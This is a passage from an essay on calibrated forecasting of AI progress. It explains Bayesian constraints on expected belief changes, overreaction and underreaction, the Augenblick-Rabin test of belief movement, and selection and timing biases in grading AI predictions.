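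A consistent forecaster must also give at most a 1/x chance that their probability for an event will ever grow to x times its current size. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance must think there is at most a 10 per cent chance that their estimate will ever reach 10 per cent. A forecaster who says 1 per cent but privately expects to say 10 per cent in a few years is already being inconsistent.

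Carlsmith argues that people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already think is true, so someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried. He credits Katja Grace with an exception. Suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8 per cent. If there isn't, a sign after one mile will tell you. You should be 80 per cent confident that you will see no sign and raise your estimate of the risk of death to 10 per cent, even though you will probably survive.

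A sceptic about AI risk may be in the same position if AGI is likely and evidence about its safety will come late. Their worry can then rise predictably as AGI approaches. But the waterfall raises the risk by only two percentage points, so such a predictable rise cannot justify a jump to 50 per cent.

### "Just update all the way"

When a forecaster's probability keeps rising, whether they should jump to the end of the trend depends on what is producing it. Some people conclude that they always should, but the forum post *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* gave a case in which the small steps are correct.

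A run of surprises in the same direction may mean that the forecaster reacts too little to evidence. Suppose someone at 20 per cent sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 but treats the ratio as 2. They move to 33 per cent, when the evidence supports 50. Once they notice the habit, they should move to 50. Extending the trend towards 100 would go beyond what the evidence supports.

A commenter on the same post describes the opposite mistake. You hear one person after another announce that they have come to believe something, and you update a little each time, even though they have all read the same technical evidence. Suppose that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, and you apply a ratio of 1.5 to each of ten announcements. Your estimate will rise from 20 per cent to about 94 per cent, when it should be 50 per cent. It rises steadily, as it would if you had been updating too slowly,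 but the right response is to lower it.

Overreacting to evidence can be more costly than underreacting. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) describes a bookmaker who knows how a person updates but cannot see the person's evidence. The bookmaker can make someone who overreacts lose an arbitrarily large amount on average, but cannot make someone who always underreacts lose anything on average.

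Suppose the invented forecaster from earlier sections overreacts to a milestone that the AI has a 10 per cent chance of reaching. The probability of the breakthrough should be 50 per cent if the AI reaches the milestone and 16.7 per cent if it misses, but the forecaster goes to 80 per cent after the milestone. The bookmaker offers a ticket for 0.65 that pays 1 if the breakthrough comes. The forecaster buys it only after the milestone, when it is worth 0.50, and so loses 0.15 on average each time. The bookmaker can make the stakes as large as they wish.

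Now suppose that the forecaster underreacts, going to 30 after the milestone and 18 after a miss. The bookmaker might offer to buy the ticket from them for 0.40. They will sell after the milestone and lose 0.10 on average, but they will also sell after a miss, which is nine times as likely, and gain 0.23. (The earlier Dutch strategy could exploit a forecaster who refused to update because that bookmaker saw the evidence and offered bets both before and after it.)

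This is an argument for caution when someone is unsure how strong the evidence is, but underreaction is still an error. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An AI forecaster with this habit would overreact to every product launch and underreact to a result that few people thought possible.

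Carlsmith adds that some old estimates were wrong. A forecaster who said 0.1 per cent last year and now thinks 10 per cent is right should say "oops" and use the new figure, rather than keep the estimate low to look consistent.

### A test of how much beliefs move

An outsider usually can't tell how strong a forecaster's evidence was. Augenblick and Rabin offer a test that doesn't require knowing this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). It compares how much a forecaster's probabilities move against how much more certain the forecaster becomes.

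They measure the movement from probability p to probability q as (q − p)², and add up these squares over time. The uncertainty of a probability p is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100. For a Bayesian, the expected movement must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty. To see why, subtract the reduction from the movement for a single step:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

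A Bayesian's next probability q must equal p on average, so the right side averages zero.

The invented forecaster starts at 20 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16:

| | Chance | Squared movement | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone reached, forecast rises to 50% | 10% | 0.0900 | 0.2500 |
| Milestone missed, forecast falls to 16.7% | 90% | 0.0011 | 0.1389 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0100 | 0.1500 |

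Uncertainty falls by 0.01 on average, from 0.16 to 0.15, which equals the average squared movement. If the forecaster instead jumped to 80 per cent after the milestone, the average squared movement would be 0.037 and the average reduction in uncertainty 0.019. Over many such forecasts, the test would show that the forecaster moves too much, because the squared movement would be almost twice the reduction in uncertainty.

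Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20 per cent more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. For sports events on the betting exchange Betfair, price movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

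AI forecasters can use the test on a probability such as "transformative AI by 2040", which has to stay between 0 and 100 per cent, but not on their median dates, which have no fixed scale. If transformative AI could arrive at any time in the next thousand years, a median that swings by a decade may be reasonable. Many published timelines give only a median, so nobody can check them this way.

The test is also poorly suited to a steady run of updates in one direction, because it mainly detects a tendency to move back towards 50 per cent. Augenblick and Rabin give an example in which such a run is correct. A politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe, and has an even chance of making one in each of the last three weeks. An observer's probability of victory starts at 12.5 per cent. If no gaffe comes, it rises each week, to 25, then 50, then 100 per cent.

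With more days and a smaller daily risk, the steps can be tiny. An observer who starts at 50 per cent might then raise their estimate by less than one percentage point a day for a hundred days. A perfect Bayesian would follow this path half the time, even though they would seem to others to be resisting the obvious conclusion.

Long runs of surprises in the same direction are natural when the forecaster started out doubting something true. In the invented forecaster's table of futures, the forecast for the breakthrough starts at 20 per cent, rises to 50 per cent if AI reaches the milestone and falls to 16.7 per cent if it doesn't. AI reaches the milestone in a quarter of the futures with the breakthrough, so across all the futures with the breakthrough the forecast averages 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 16.7, or 25 per cent, five points above where it started. If the breakthrough is coming, the evidence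 will tend to push forecasts upwards, and the forecaster can't correct for this in advance without already knowing that it is coming.

A run of updates in the same direction is still grounds for suspicion, because biased forecasters produce more of them. How suspicious it is depends on how likely and how large the possible falls were. If rises and falls were equally likely each time, ten rises in a row would happen about 0.1 per cent of the time. If each update had a 90 per cent chance of being a small rise and a 10 per cent chance of being a large fall, the same run would happen about 35 per cent of the time. It therefore helps to ask the forecaster what would have lowered the forecast, and how likely that seemed beforehand. A forecaster who can't name anything has probably been updating badly.

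### Which surprises become famous

All of these methods can fail if the surprises are a biased sample. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of the 12 on its list and judged that four had failed by overestimating AI. These included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only successful prediction was the Olympiad gold medal.

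A reader of that list would conclude that people overestimate AI, and a reader of Todd's would conclude that they underestimate it. Bold predictions attract attention, so a list of famous predictions will include many that overestimated progress, while a list of famous achievements will include many that beat the forecasts, because achievements that everyone expected get little attention. A forecaster therefore can't use either list to estimate how often AI does better than expected.

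Fixed sets of questions are much better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The choice of questions can still skew the results. A tournament mostly about benchmarks would have shown a large bias in 2023, while Prieto's broader set showed none overall.

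Timing creates another bias, even in a fixed set of questions. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and ten have arrived by the end of 2026. The other 90 can't count as failures until the end of 2030, so anyone who scores only the settled questions will find that events with a 20 per cent forecast happened every time. A fair test compares the ten arrivals with the number the forecaster expected by the end of 2026.

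Todd's scoring has a mild form of this problem. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but rarely too high. The gap between 32 and 94 per cent on FrontierMath is far too wide for this to explain, but closer results should be checked again in January. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. That question can resolve before the deadline only if the answer is "yes".
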